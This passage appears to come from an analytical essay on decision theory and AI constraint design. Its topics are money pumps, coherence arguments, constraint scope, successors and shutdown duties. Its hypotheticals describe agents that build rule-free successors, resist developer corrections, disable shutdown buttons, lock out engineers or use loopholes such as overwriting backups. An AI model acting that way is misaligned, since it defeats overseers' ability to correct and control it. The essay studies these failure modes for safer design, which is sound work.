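The agent with the risk limit could avoid the money pump by deciding at the start to keep C and then doing so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, because a resolute agent follows a plan that it would not choose if it were starting from its present position. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might choose resolutely, and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

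| How the agent keeps to its plan | Objection |
|---|---|
| It follows the plan even though it prefers to deviate. | Acting against one's overall preference at the moment of choice is irrational. |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan. | If it has to change its preferences to escape, the original ones still seem irrational. |
| It becomes unable to deviate. | Adopting a plan doesn't normally remove the ability to abandon it. |
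| It has a higher-order preference for being steadfast. | That preference belongs among its overall preferences, which the axioms already cover. |
| It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome. | A past decision is no reason to keep to a plan once the reasons for it have gone. |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate. | This doesn't help an agent that prefers to deviate. |

Gustafsson also objects that changing preferences or removing the ability to deviate would be an extra option that the original problem doesn't contain. If someone adds that option but makes it expensive enough, the agent will reject it and face the original pump again.

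These objections are strong against someone who wants to show that the original preferences are rational, but they matter less to a designer who wants a system that doesn't lose money. Gustafsson makes this distinction when discussing agents that change their preferences, writing that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". A designer may be happy to concede that point. If a designer can build a system that can't abandon its plan, it doesn't matter that humans can't bind themselves just by deciding to.

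Kosonen's objection is harder for a designer to dismiss, because it concerns what the resolute agent does. In the example with the very bad outcome, a resolute agent keeps the gamble even after learning that the choice matters. It then knowingly takes a 49% chance of disaster for a trivial benefit, when it could choose to get nothing instead, without penalty. Kosonen concludes that no reasonable theory recommends this.

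### A risk allowance for the whole plan

A limit on a whole policy, as in a constrained Markov decision process, is a practical form of resolute choice. The agent applies the limit only once, when it picks its policy, and then follows that policy.

The Independence Money Pump can't work on this agent. Keeping C for free has the same total risk as paying 5 units to keep it, and has more task value, so the agent refuses both offers. If the project goes ahead, the agent carries out C at a 5% risk, because its limit applies to the risk of the whole plan, including the 80% chance of cancellation.

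One way to implement this is to make the remaining allowance part of the agent's state. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) describes policies that choose both an action and the budget for the next step. The agent has to respect its budget, then maximize reward, and minimize cost only to break ties. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that starts with a 1% budget could choose C and set its next budget to 5%, since it will use that budget only one time in five. If the project goes ahead, keeping C is consistent with the agent's new budget. The agent doesn't have to act against its current goal, because the budget already reflects the relevant part of its history.

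Gustafsson could still ask why a cancellation that didn't happen should justify a 5% risk now. As with the cap on dam failures, the reply is that the designer set a limit on the total, but this is a weaker reason when the agent is meant to follow the rule every time.

The defence also depends on never resetting the allowance. If a restart or a new task gives the agent a fresh 1% limit just after the project goes ahead, the agent will switch from C to A. An agent that foresees the reset will pay to prevent the switch, so the pump works again.

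*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter budget, which the agent must never exceed in any possible course of events. Standard planning and learning algorithms can solve the problem once the accumulated cost is part of the state. If the budget is too small for even one violation, C is unacceptable whether or not the project might be cancelled. The agent's preference therefore never reverses, which removes the money pump, but only by returning to zero tolerance.

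### Is refusing a violation a loss?

Barrington answers money-pump arguments differently. These arguments are supposed to show that an agent will act in a way certain to bring about a worse outcome than it could have had. But an agent with absolute duties doesn't judge its acts only by their outcomes. If it gives up a better outcome to avoid violating a duty, it isn't worse off by its own standards.

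A good defence of the lexicographic agent is that when it pays to remove a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, it gets something it ranks above the fee. The payment is a loss only if we count task value alone.

The reply works less well for agents that tolerate small risks, including those following Barrington's own rounding rule. Suppose Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. Under the rule, he should pull the trigger only while he doesn't know whether the next chamber is loaded. Someone threatens to tell him before he acts, unless he pays one unit of value to pull the trigger now. If he refuses, he hears the answer and doesn't pull the trigger, which gives him an expected value of −10. He pays because paying gives him an expected value of about −1.011.

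Ronnie could have refused to pay, listened, and pulled the trigger anyway, for an expected value of about −0.011. Amber's chance of dying is 1% under either plan, so Ronnie gave up a unit of value without making a killing any less likely. The agent with the risk limit does the same when it pays 5 units to keep C.

Barrington could answer that the free plan differs from the paid one because it requires Ronnie to pull the trigger even if he hears that the chamber is loaded, which would be a deliberate killing. By paying, he avoids having to make that choice. Under Gustafsson's test, two outcomes are the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. If a rational agent may care about this difference, then the two plans have different outcomes and Ronnie gets something for his money.

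On this reading, Ronnie's payment keeps him from knowingly breaking his duty but doesn't help Amber. That might be acceptable in a theory of what makes a person blameworthy, but a designer who adds a constraint to an AI system usually wants fewer people to die.

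## Whether coherence pressure would erode constraints

Money pumps are arguments about what a rational agent would prefer. Some AI researchers have drawn a prediction from them. If exploitable preferences are expensive, capable systems will tend to lose them, and a system built never to break a rule may come to break it for a large enough gain. This is a coherence argument, an argument that capable agents will come to maximize expected utility because those that don't lose or waste resources. Applied to constraints, it has four steps:

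1. If an agent's preferences break one of the four axioms, someone can exploit it.
2. Exploitation costs the agent resources.
3. Training, competition or the agent's own self-correction removes such costs.
4. What remains is a real-valued utility, which puts a finite price on violations.

### Three versions of the argument

Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that markets and evolution both gradually reduce irrational behavior. Adversaries exploit an agent's inconsistencies to take its money, and competing species exploit each other's mistakes until natural selection removes those mistakes. These forces act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but an AI system that can examine and improve itself has a reason to remove every possible weakness, provided that doing so doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro thinks this process converges on a rational economic agent.

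*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues for coherence without relying on an exploiter. In its example, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If Robert pays for only what costs less than $500,000 per life saved, he buys the machine and the training but not the transplant. If his choices fit no such price, he could save more people by spending the same money differently. So if he saves as many lives as he can, he will act as though he had put a price on a life, even if he finds doing so taboo. Yudkowsky makes the fairly modest claim about machines that if humans can't see a powerful system wasting what it wants, it will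 look to them like an expected-utility maximizer.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes an even weaker claim, which is harder to refute. It argues that incentives make coherence more likely but don't guarantee it. An agent may reform its own preferences in response to these incentives. They can also influence the people and selection processes that produce the agent, or act through competition with more coherent agents. Grace doesn't know how strong the incentives are, and observes that after hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described.

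### Robert's budget and the agent's risk limit

Robert's $500,000 is a shadow price. He doesn't care about money at all, and the figure only measures what his last dollars could have bought elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that Robert might hear of a program that would save 100,000 people for $200 million. That is $2,000 a life, 1/250 of the price he normally accepts, but he would turn it down because he has only $100 million.

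An agent with a 1% risk limit is in much the same position as Robert, with the risk limit in place of his budget and task value in place of lives. To use its allowance well, it has to value risk consistently, at about 1,796 units of task value per unit of risk for the three plans. This doesn't imply that it would exceed its limit to gain task value at that rate. The limit, unlike Robert's budget, is part of the agent itself, so the agent might be able to change it. But an argument for using a fixed allowance efficiently gives the agent no reason to want a larger one.

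Another of Yudkowsky's examples also fails to count against a lexicographic agent. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with, and no single exchange rate is consistent with all her trades. If Alice instead gives oranges lexicographic priority over apples, she makes the first trade and refuses the other two. She ends up with three oranges and no apples, which she prefers to what she started with.

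In a finite problem, a lexicographic agent never picks a dominated strategy, meaning one that does strictly worse than another, because it always prefers a strategy that is better in one respect and no worse in the other. If expected utility has to be a single real number, this agent is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that an agent we can't view as an expected-utility maximizer always follows some dominated strategy.

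Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds the same gap in the broader argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. The agent in the Lexi-Pessimist Pump pays the same fee however small the risk it removes, but it never suffers a guaranteed loss, so Bales calls its weakness "quasi-exploitability". Omohundro's definition of exploitation requires the agent to lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. This case doesn't meet that definition either, because the fee slightly reduces the agent's risk.

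Bales doubts that capable systems will avoid quasi-exploitation too. A system that cared about suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers might count infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed amount to reduce any chance of it. An adversary may also struggle to take money from such a system. If a stranger asks for £100 and promises infinite value in return, the system must consider whether handing over the money is the best way to pursue infinite value with £100. It probably isn't, since the stranger may be lying.

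A lexicographic agent would spend its resources on whatever most reduced the risk of violating its constraint, so it would turn down most strangers who offered to sell it a small reduction. But it would also spend nothing on its task, so its designer has more reason to worry that it will neglect the task than that someone will trick it out of its resources.

Bales suggests that a better version of the argument might drop continuity and keep only the axioms that arguments from exploitation support. A lexicographic agent already satisfies those axioms, so this version gives it no reason to change.

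### Thornley's objection

The best-known attack on coherence arguments concerns a different axiom. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that these arguments need a theorem showing that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, and that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect violations to exploitation, but they depend on assumptions that may be false of AI systems.

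Thornley mainly disputes the claim that capable agents must have complete preferences. Suppose an agent can't compare a Fabergé egg with its wedding album, and adding or subtracting a dollar doesn't help. It might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar poorer even though it foresaw both offers. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It may still trade away the egg, but it will then keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent with transitive preferences and foresight can always follow this policy without acting against any of its preferences. Capable systems could therefore have incomplete preferences without losing anything.

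One of several replies was that the important result is the complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky's essay had already named as the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, the statistician Abraham Wald's theorem is that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. Thornley answers that the theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. It also assumes that the payoff in each situation is a single number, so it can't show that an agent with a two-part payoff has to merge the parts.

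Other critics said they had meant by "coherence theorems" only theorems relevant to coherence. Thornley accepted that such theorems exist, but pointed out that they don't support the argument's first premise. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds after all if the aim is to predict how a system behaves rather than how it makes decisions internally.

This dispute matters little for inviolable constraints, because lexicographic agents have complete preferences. So do agents with a risk limit, as long as their designer has specified how to rank plans that exceed it. Only a bare filter, which doesn't rank forbidden actions against each other, leaves the kind of gap in preferences that Thornley defends.

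Thornley's policy also works badly for an agent that violates independence. In the Independence Money Pump, an agent with a 1% limit on each choice pays 5 units to keep plan C, because it would otherwise accept a free switch to plan A once the project was going ahead. If it adopts the policy and refuses to pay, it can't switch to A later, because it ranked A below the plan it turned down. It then has to carry out C at a 5% risk, even though it now strictly prefers A. The policy has no downside for an agent with incomplete preferences, but for this agent it is another form of resolute choice, with the problems that Gustafsson and Kosonen found.

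### Whether the losses are worth removing

The first step of the argument therefore holds for an agent with a risk limit, but the losses may be too small for anything to remove them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become a maximizer. Proponents of the argument also have to show that the change is worth making.

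Bales argues that agents often won't benefit from making their preferences consistent to avoid exploitation. This protection is useful only if the agent meets an exploiter who knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means, which might include owning some rare mineral that the agent wants. Such an exploiter can usually find an easier method. Fraudsters lie, investors use better information and governments make threats, and all of these work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences.

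Making an agent consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into improving its other abilities, such as analyzing financial markets. Maximizing expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, although an agent might approximate it. And if an agent builds a consistent successor, the successor may pursue things the agent doesn't want.

Institutions that face stiff competition seem to tolerate some inconsistency. Suppose that on a three-person company board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Companies with such boards survive, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which suggests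 that intelligence doesn't always bring consistency.

Bales therefore concludes only that exploitation will push advanced systems towards maximizing expected utility mostly in situations they are likely to meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious danger.

This weaker conclusion may still be a problem for agents that apply a risk limit to each choice. Their inconsistency appears whenever they commit to a plan that might not go ahead and later learn that it will, which happens constantly in ordinary work, even without an adversary. An agent that repeatedly gives up resources to avoid its own later decisions will accumulate small losses that its developers can see.

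### Two directions of repair

Suppose such an agent does reform. With a 1% limit on each choice, it picks plan A over plan C, but it switches to C if there is an 80% chance that someone will cancel the project first. The independence axiom requires it to make the same choice in both cases.

The agent can satisfy independence by picking C both times or A both times. It will pick C if it adopts a penalty below 1,800, C's break-even penalty, and A if it adopts a higher penalty or gives violations lexicographic priority. Grace expects reformed agents to end up close to where they started. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on about twelve. That expectation doesn't favor either repair here, because each changes exactly one of the agent's two answers.

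The table shows how the agents fare when they start with C and meet the exploiter.

| Agent | What it does | Expected task value | Risk of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% limit on each choice | Pays 5 units to keep C | 15 | 1% |
| Lexicographic priority, or a penalty above 1,800 | Refuses to pay, and switches to A if the project goes ahead | 2 | none |
| Penalty below 1,800 | Refuses to pay, and keeps C | 20 | 1% |
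| 1% limit on the whole plan | Refuses to pay, and keeps C | 20 | 1% |

A selection process that counts only task value will favor the exploited agent over the strict one, 15 to 2, although nobody can exploit the strict one. The process removes caution, and it removes incoherence only when doing so raises task value. If it also deducts for each violation, the strict agent overtakes the exploited one at a deduction of 1,300 and the other two at 1,800. Consistency requires the agent's two answers to match, but the scoring determines which answer the process favors.

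The agent with a limit on its whole plan violates independence, but it does as well here as the agent with a low penalty, and no benefit is large enough to make it exceed its limit. If there is no chance that the project will be cancelled, it still refuses C, while the agent with the low penalty accepts C's 5% risk.

An agent can also come to satisfy continuity by becoming stricter. A lexicographic agent uses task value only to break ties in the risk of violation, and learned risk estimates almost never tie, so most of the effort it spends calculating task value is wasted. Under pressure to save effort, it could stop calculating task value and rank plans only by their risk of violation. A real-valued utility can represent that ranking, which satisfies all four axioms, yet no amount of task value would make the agent accept a higher risk of violation. So even if pressure for coherence does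 produce a real-valued utility, that utility need not allow trade-offs between the constraint and task value. Developers would probably change such an agent because it would be useless to them, even though it would already be coherent.

### What the agent counts as a loss

Another objection is that coherence doesn't restrict behavior at all. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor maximizes a function that assigns 1 to making exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Bales agrees that we learn nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility if we know nothing about its utilities.

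The same trick that excused Ronnie also excuses the agent with a risk limit. If the agent's utility function assigns more utility to C under a paid commitment than to C chosen in full knowledge of the risk, the agent did not waste the 5 units.

Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out a behavior, because it can still make the behavior less likely. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on what it wants, which an observer may not be able to tell from its actions. In Grace's example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could invent a preference that explains these choices, but if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and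 more money, it has a reason to change.

In Grace's terms, whether the agent with the risk limit has a problem depends on what it wants. If it cares about never knowingly running a large risk, it gained something it values by giving up the 5 units and has no reason to change. If it cares only about how many violations happen, it gained nothing by giving them up.

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that training determines what agents want. Reinforcement learning that grades final results gives low reward to any strategy that goes in circles, so it would remove a preference for one particular sequence of twitches. This is a reasonable prediction about systems trained on results, but it depends on an assumption about what developers will reward, which coherence theorems don't provide. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, these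 arguments apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

An agent can also lose a constraint in training without any exploitation. Benavoli and colleagues consider a system that learns from people's choices and treats the value of shutting down as independent of everything else. If people sometimes want it to shut down and sometimes want it to stay on, it learns whichever preference is more common in the data. The resulting utility is coherent but wrong in all the less common cases.

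### When reward punishes violations

Barrington argues that agents with absolute constraints face no pressure to start maximizing expected value. The argument depends on Barrington's own training proposal, which penalizes unacceptably risky acts even when they turn out well. An agent that dropped its constraint would earn less reward. If forced to choose between killing someone and allowing an arbitrarily bad outcome, the agent would learn that killing doesn't maximize reward. Barrington concludes that coherence arguments rest on the false assumption that reward depends only on the value of outcomes.

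This argument is right about which way such training pushes, but the punishment has to exceed anything the agent could gain. If plan C is worth 1,000 instead of 100, an agent that loses 100 for picking it still nets 900 and will learn to pick it. The designer therefore has to cap the task reward or withhold it after a forbidden act, which is again the problem of choosing a large enough penalty.

An agent trained in this way is also still an expected-utility maximizer. It maximizes expected reward, and the reward includes its own conduct. In effect, Barrington deliberately chooses a utility under which the constrained behavior is optimal, as Shah's objection does in theory. A stronger form of the reply is therefore that pressure to maximize is harmless if what the agent maximizes already contains the constraint.

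The reward can also reinforce deliberate ignorance. Ronnie paid to pull the trigger before anyone could tell him whether the next chamber was loaded. If the reward penalizes risk as Ronnie estimates it, he avoids the penalty by paying and gets a better result than if he had listened, so training would teach him to pay to stay ignorant. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on what Ronnie could have found out, and someone would have to judge that in every case.

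Barrington's other design, in which a vetoer blocks a maximizer's dangerous acts, depends on the vetoer instead of the reward. The maximizer still has a motive to find dangerous acts that the vetoer fails to recognize. Omohundro warned that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to changing itself as a problem to solve if the change serves its goals. Even if its designers gave it a revulsion to modifying its own code, it might build other agents to do the work. A maximizer could similarly look for ways around a veto. The revulsion example also suggests that writing a constraint into an agent's goals may not be enough if the wording leaves a loophole.

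Both designs address only pressure from training. Once a system is in use, its users and rivals may reward behavior that it was penalized for in training.

### Competition without coherence

Competition can erode a constraint even if nobody exploits an inconsistency. An agent that gives up task value for safety may achieve less than one that doesn't. If customers or developers keep whichever system achieves more, they will replace the careful one.

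With the original three plans, a lexicographic agent earns 10 units a round from plan A, and a rival that picks plan C earns 100. If violations have no consequences, the rival stays ahead forever. Suppose instead that an agent that commits a violation is shut down permanently but keeps what it has earned. Plan C carries a 5% risk of violation each round, so the rival lasts 20 rounds on average and earns about 2,000 units in all. The lexicographic agent passes that total after 200 rounds. A rival that picks plan B, with its 0.1% risk, earns 12 units a round, and the lexicographic agent overtakes its expected total to date after about 380 rounds.

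Enforcement can therefore make caution competitive, but not for an agent that gives up any amount of value for a negligible reduction in risk. In the earlier example, one plan has a 0.001% risk, and the other has a 0.0010001% risk but is worth a million times as much. If this choice comes up every round, the lexicographic agent picks the first plan and lasts 100,000 rounds on average. An agent that picks the second plan lasts about 99,990 rounds and earns a million times as much in each, an advantage too large for any realistic level of enforcement to offset.

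An agent with a risk limit is less exposed to this pressure, because it ignores differences in risk below the limit and uses all the risk it is allowed. It falls behind only when the best plans are over the limit. Under a 1% limit, the randomizing agent earns 28.2 units a round, while a rival that always picks C earns 100. If C is worth 1,000, they earn 208 and 1,000, and each extra percentage point of permitted risk would earn the limited agent another 198 units. That gain is the limit's shadow price, and the incentive to loosen the limit is greatest when it is highest.

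This competitive pressure does not depend on the axioms. An agent with a penalty of 5,000 satisfies all four, and it also picks A and loses to the same rivals. Competition favors a penalty that matches the harm a violation does to the agent that commits it. If other people bear most of the harm, that penalty will be too low, and a coherent agent with a higher penalty will face the same pressure to lower it.

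## How a constraint's scope affects self-modification and successors

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor could remove its constraint itself. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the constraint's scope, meaning whose violations count and when. Designers have to choose a scope whichever representation they use, because a penalty, a lexicographic priority or a risk limit determines how much violations matter but not which ones the agent counts. They have three main options:

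- A present-act scope counts only violations that the agent commits with its current act.
- A lifetime scope counts all the agent's own violations, now and later.
- A universal scope counts violations by anyone, at any time.

### Side constraints and a "utilitarianism of rights"

In 1974, Robert Nozick drew a related distinction between a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims for the fewest violations overall, and side constraints, which forbid you to violate a right even if that would prevent more violations. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) illustrates the distinction with a case in which someone will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Minimizing violations would require you to kill. Deontologists, who think that producing the best outcome is sometimes wrong, usually have side constraints in mind. According to Lazar's *Duty and Doubt*, they hold that people must attend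 to their own wrongdoing first rather than minimize wrongdoing overall.

Nozick's distinction rules out a universal scope for side constraints but leaves open whether they apply to the present act or a lifetime. *Relativized Rankings* (Hammerton 2020) illustrates the choice with Raskolnikov, who correctly expects to give in to homicidal urges and kill several people in the next few days. He can prevent this only by killing one person now, perhaps because he would then go to prison. One view is that he should kill now, because the constraint gives him the aim of not killing and killing once is the closest he can come to achieving it. Opponents reply that if preventing someone else's murders can't justify killing an innocent person, preventing his own can't either.

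To build a constraint into an agent that picks the highest-ranked outcome, a designer has to express the constraint as a ranking of outcomes. Brown shows that a single ranking shared by all agents can't express a side constraint. Suppose Ann violates a right in one world and Bob violates one in another. Under the constraint, Ann must choose the world where Bob is the violator and Bob must choose the world where Ann is, so a shared ranking would have to put each world above the other, which is impossible.

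The solution is to let the ranking depend on who is choosing. Each agent then ranks worlds by its own violations, which gives the constraint a lifetime scope. For a present-act scope, Hammerton makes the ranking depend on the time as well, so the agent always ranks killing someone now as worse than any number of killings by other people, or by itself at other times. Brown denies that agents with different rankings are all maximizing a single good, but a designer who only wants the right choices can ignore this objection.

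Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to using a ranking at all. "Do not kill" is a rule about acts. If we restate it as a rule against bringing about situations in which I kill someone now, it becomes hard to explain why "I" and "now" matter so much. This is a serious puzzle for a moral theory, but a designer can answer it on practical grounds, because the designer is responsible for what this particular agent does and may not trust it to judge which violations would prevent worse ones.

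### A successor without the rule

Suppose an assistant manages a company's file storage and must not delete backups. With this rule in place, its work will produce a task value of 10. Without the rule, the work would produce a value of 100 but would involve deleting three backups next month. The assistant can remove the rule from its own code, or build a successor without the rule and hand over the job.

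| Option | Task value | Deletions by the current act | Deletions by the assistant over its lifetime | Deletions by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the rule from its own code | 100 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Build a successor without the rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under a present-act scope, all three options tie at zero violations, so the assistant picks one that gives up the rule. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the assistant multiplies it by zero. Writing code doesn't count as deleting a backup, so a menu filter also fails unless the designer forbids building the successor as well.

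Under a lifetime scope, the assistant won't remove its own rule if the penalty for each deletion is above 90 / 3 = 30. But it will build the successor however large the penalty is, because another agent will do the deleting. Only the universal scope rules out both removing the rule and building the successor.

A designer could extend the lifetime scope by counting a successor's violations as the assistant's own. The designer would then have to define what counts as a successor. The assistant might instead get the backups deleted by writing a script, hiring an outside system without the rule, or persuading an employee to do it. The more of these the designer counts as successors, the closer the scope comes to including everyone's violations.

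### When an agent keeps its own goals

The lifetime agent's refusal to rewrite itself is an example of a more general result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges possible rewrites by its present one. This result showed that at least one of the agent's best policies leaves the utility function unchanged. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that essentially all of them do.

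Their proof requires the agent to predict how a modification would change its later behavior and to evaluate that behavior by its current goals. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent then gets a perfect score whatever it does, so it stops trying to win at chess. An agent that meets both conditions would foresee this, judge it by the original utility function, and leave the bug alone.

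These results protect a constraint only if the agent's current goals give weight to future violations. Under a present-act scope, the assistant's current goals give no weight to deletions it makes tomorrow. If it keeps the rule, though, it will rank deletion last tomorrow. By its current goals it does better without the rule then, so it has a reason to remove the rule today.

Discounting can also undermine a lifetime scope, just as it weakened the penalty for the robot that fell from a shelf. With a penalty of 5,000 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent will remove its rule for an immediate gain of 90 if the only resulting violation comes at least 400 steps later.

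### One violation now to prevent two later

A lifetime scope can also require violations. Suppose the assistant learns that an update will remove its rule tonight, and that it would then delete two backups. It can block the update only by deleting a third backup, which contains the update. If avoiding violations has lexicographic priority, an assistant with a lifetime scope deletes the third backup, because one deletion is fewer than two. With a present-act scope, it refuses. With a universal scope, it deletes the third backup, and would do the same if some other system were going to delete the other two.

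The assistant has the same reason to block the update whether the update is a mistake or a deliberate correction. If its developers decide that the rule was badly worded and try to replace it, an assistant whose constraint covers its whole lifetime may resist, because it still counts future violations by the old wording. A lifetime scope can therefore prevent developers from correcting a constraint, as well as preventing the agent from removing it.

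Several agents with lifetime scopes can also make things worse for each other. Suppose each of two copies of the assistant can delete one backup now, which would save the other copy from having to delete two later. Each refuses, because the deletion would only add to its own total, and each ends up deleting two backups. If both had broken the rule, each would have deleted only one. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) raises this kind of objection to agent-relative rankings. It argues that a moral theory is implausible if everyone could have more reason to prefer the world where all act wrongly. Counting the copies as one agent solves the problem here but requires each copy to break the rule.

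A universal scope is far more demanding. With a finite penalty of 5,000 per deletion, preventing a million deletions around the world is worth five billion units, so the assistant would have little reason to spend time on its own job. With a lexicographic priority, it would give up all its task value to prevent one more deletion, and might lock employees out of the storage system or take over other companies' computers. A limit on everyone's total deletions may be impossible to meet because other people may already have exceeded it.

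### Forbidding the successor itself

A designer who wants to keep the present-act scope can add a second rule against building or becoming an agent that lacks the first. The assistant then can't build the successor in the table, but it can build one that has the first rule and lacks the second. That successor can build another with neither rule. To prevent this, the second rule must also apply to itself, so that every successor must have both rules.

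The assistant also has to recognize which successors meet this requirement. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). An assistant that had to check arbitrary successors would face the same difficulty. Nayebi also shows that checking can be practical over a limited period, so the assistant could build only successors that pass such a check. But this would exclude some safe successors and guarantee nothing after the period ended.

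Banning all self-modification would block useful changes, although it would be simpler. Everitt and colleagues point out that some modifications make an agent faster while leaving its behavior essentially the same, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only those. An agent that meets their two conditions needs no ban, because it can accept such improvements and still keep its goals.

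### Duties not to interfere with shutdown

Barrington proposes a duty not to interfere with a shutdown button, along with a duty to comply when someone presses it. The scope of these duties determines what the system can do if it would still rather stay on.

With a present-act scope, the system can build a successor on another computer, without a shutdown button, and then shut down when asked. It has not touched its own button, but the work that people wanted to stop continues. A widely used definition of corrigibility, which Nayebi adopts, therefore separately requires that any successors also respect shutdown commands.

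*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that its agent will pass on its shutdown behavior to successors because it has an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes this behavior. Everitt and colleagues study the same mechanism, which works only if the agent cares about future shutdown behavior. The paper separately argues that the agent won't press or disable its own button. That argument assumes that the task reward contains no explicit incentive concerning the button.

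A lifetime scope deals with future disobedience, but it can backfire if the system has to trade its duty to obey shutdown commands against its duty not to interfere with the shutdown button. Suppose the system predicts that a fault it can't repair will make it ignore two shutdown commands next week. It can disable the button today so that nobody can give the commands, which replaces two failures to comply with one act of interference. Shutting itself down now would avoid all three violations, but the same definition of corrigibility says that an agent should have no incentive to shut itself down, because an agent with that incentive would be of little use.

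A universal scope for shutdown duties gives the system a reason to do what the duties were meant to prevent. The system might ignore its own shutdown button if staying on let it force two other systems to obey their shutdown commands, because it would commit one violation and prevent two. It might also lock engineers out of the control room to stop them from tampering with the button.

### Permitted acts that are nearly as bad

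Even if the scope is right, an optimizer may find a permitted act that does almost as much harm as the forbidden one. Suppose deleting the backups has a task value of 100, overwriting them with blank files has 98, and compressing old logs has 10. A rule against deletion removes only the first option, so the assistant overwrites the backups. The company loses the same data, and the assistant loses only two units of task value. If the designer then forbids overwriting, the assistant moves on to the next most valuable act, which may be just as harmful.

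Defining the violation by its result closes many of these loopholes. A rule against causing the loss of a backup covers deletion, overwriting and building a successor that will do either. But "causing" can also include failing to repair a disk or letting a careless employee keep access. The broader the definition, the more the assistant has to do to prevent losses, even if the constraint's stated scope is only its own conduct.

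Another remedy is to count the harm in ordinary value too. Barrington thinks that whatever makes an act a serious violation should usually also make its outcome worse. If losing the backups lowers an option's value by 95, overwriting them is worth only 3 and the assistant compresses the logs. This works well if the designer has valued the data correctly. But Barrington's first reason for absolute constraints was to have a failsafe in case a system's goals are wrong, and the same error may affect the value the system gives to the harm.

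### Why no scope is both stable and undemanding

None of the three scopes is enough alone, because the two that take little of the agent's time let it escape the constraint, and the one that covers successors makes it police everyone else. The best compromise is probably a present-act scope with a self-applying ban on removing the rule or building successors without it. With this combination, the agent doesn't have to police anyone else, may not break the rule now to prevent later violations, and has no reason to stop its developers from changing the rule. The constraint is stable as long as the ban covers every way the agent could remove it.

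That is hard to guarantee, because the ban leaves the motive in place. The assistant would still produce 100 units instead of 10 if it had no rule tomorrow. It can't remove the rule itself, but it might give its developers true, one-sided reasons to remove it, or leave a security hole open in the hope that someone else will. A designer can forbid these acts too, but has to anticipate each further way an agent might get free of a constraint it would be better off without.

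## Whether current AI models trade constraints for results

Penalties, lexicographic priorities and risk limits lead to different choices as the stakes or the risk change, so experiments can in principle distinguish them. Some experiments on language models have incrementally varied the incentive to break a rule, but most only count how often models break one.

### What a test has to vary

Suppose an agent can choose between plan A, which is worth 10 and carries no risk of violation, and plan C, whose value and risk the experimenter controls. The table shows the highest risk at which each agent would still pick C.

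| Agent | C worth 100 | C worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5,000 | 1.8% | 19.8% |
| Lexicographic priority | 0% | 0% |
| 1% risk limit, no randomizing | 1% | 1% |

Only the agent with a penalty accepts more risk as the stakes rise. To tell a penalty from a limit, the experimenter has to raise the stakes as well as vary the risk, and see whether the switching point moves, because at fixed stakes both agents switch abruptly.

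A model that never violates a constraint in experiments may still be giving violations a large finite penalty rather than ruling them out. An agent with a penalty of five million would turn down a 5% risk of violation until C was worth about 250,000, and few experiments offer that much.

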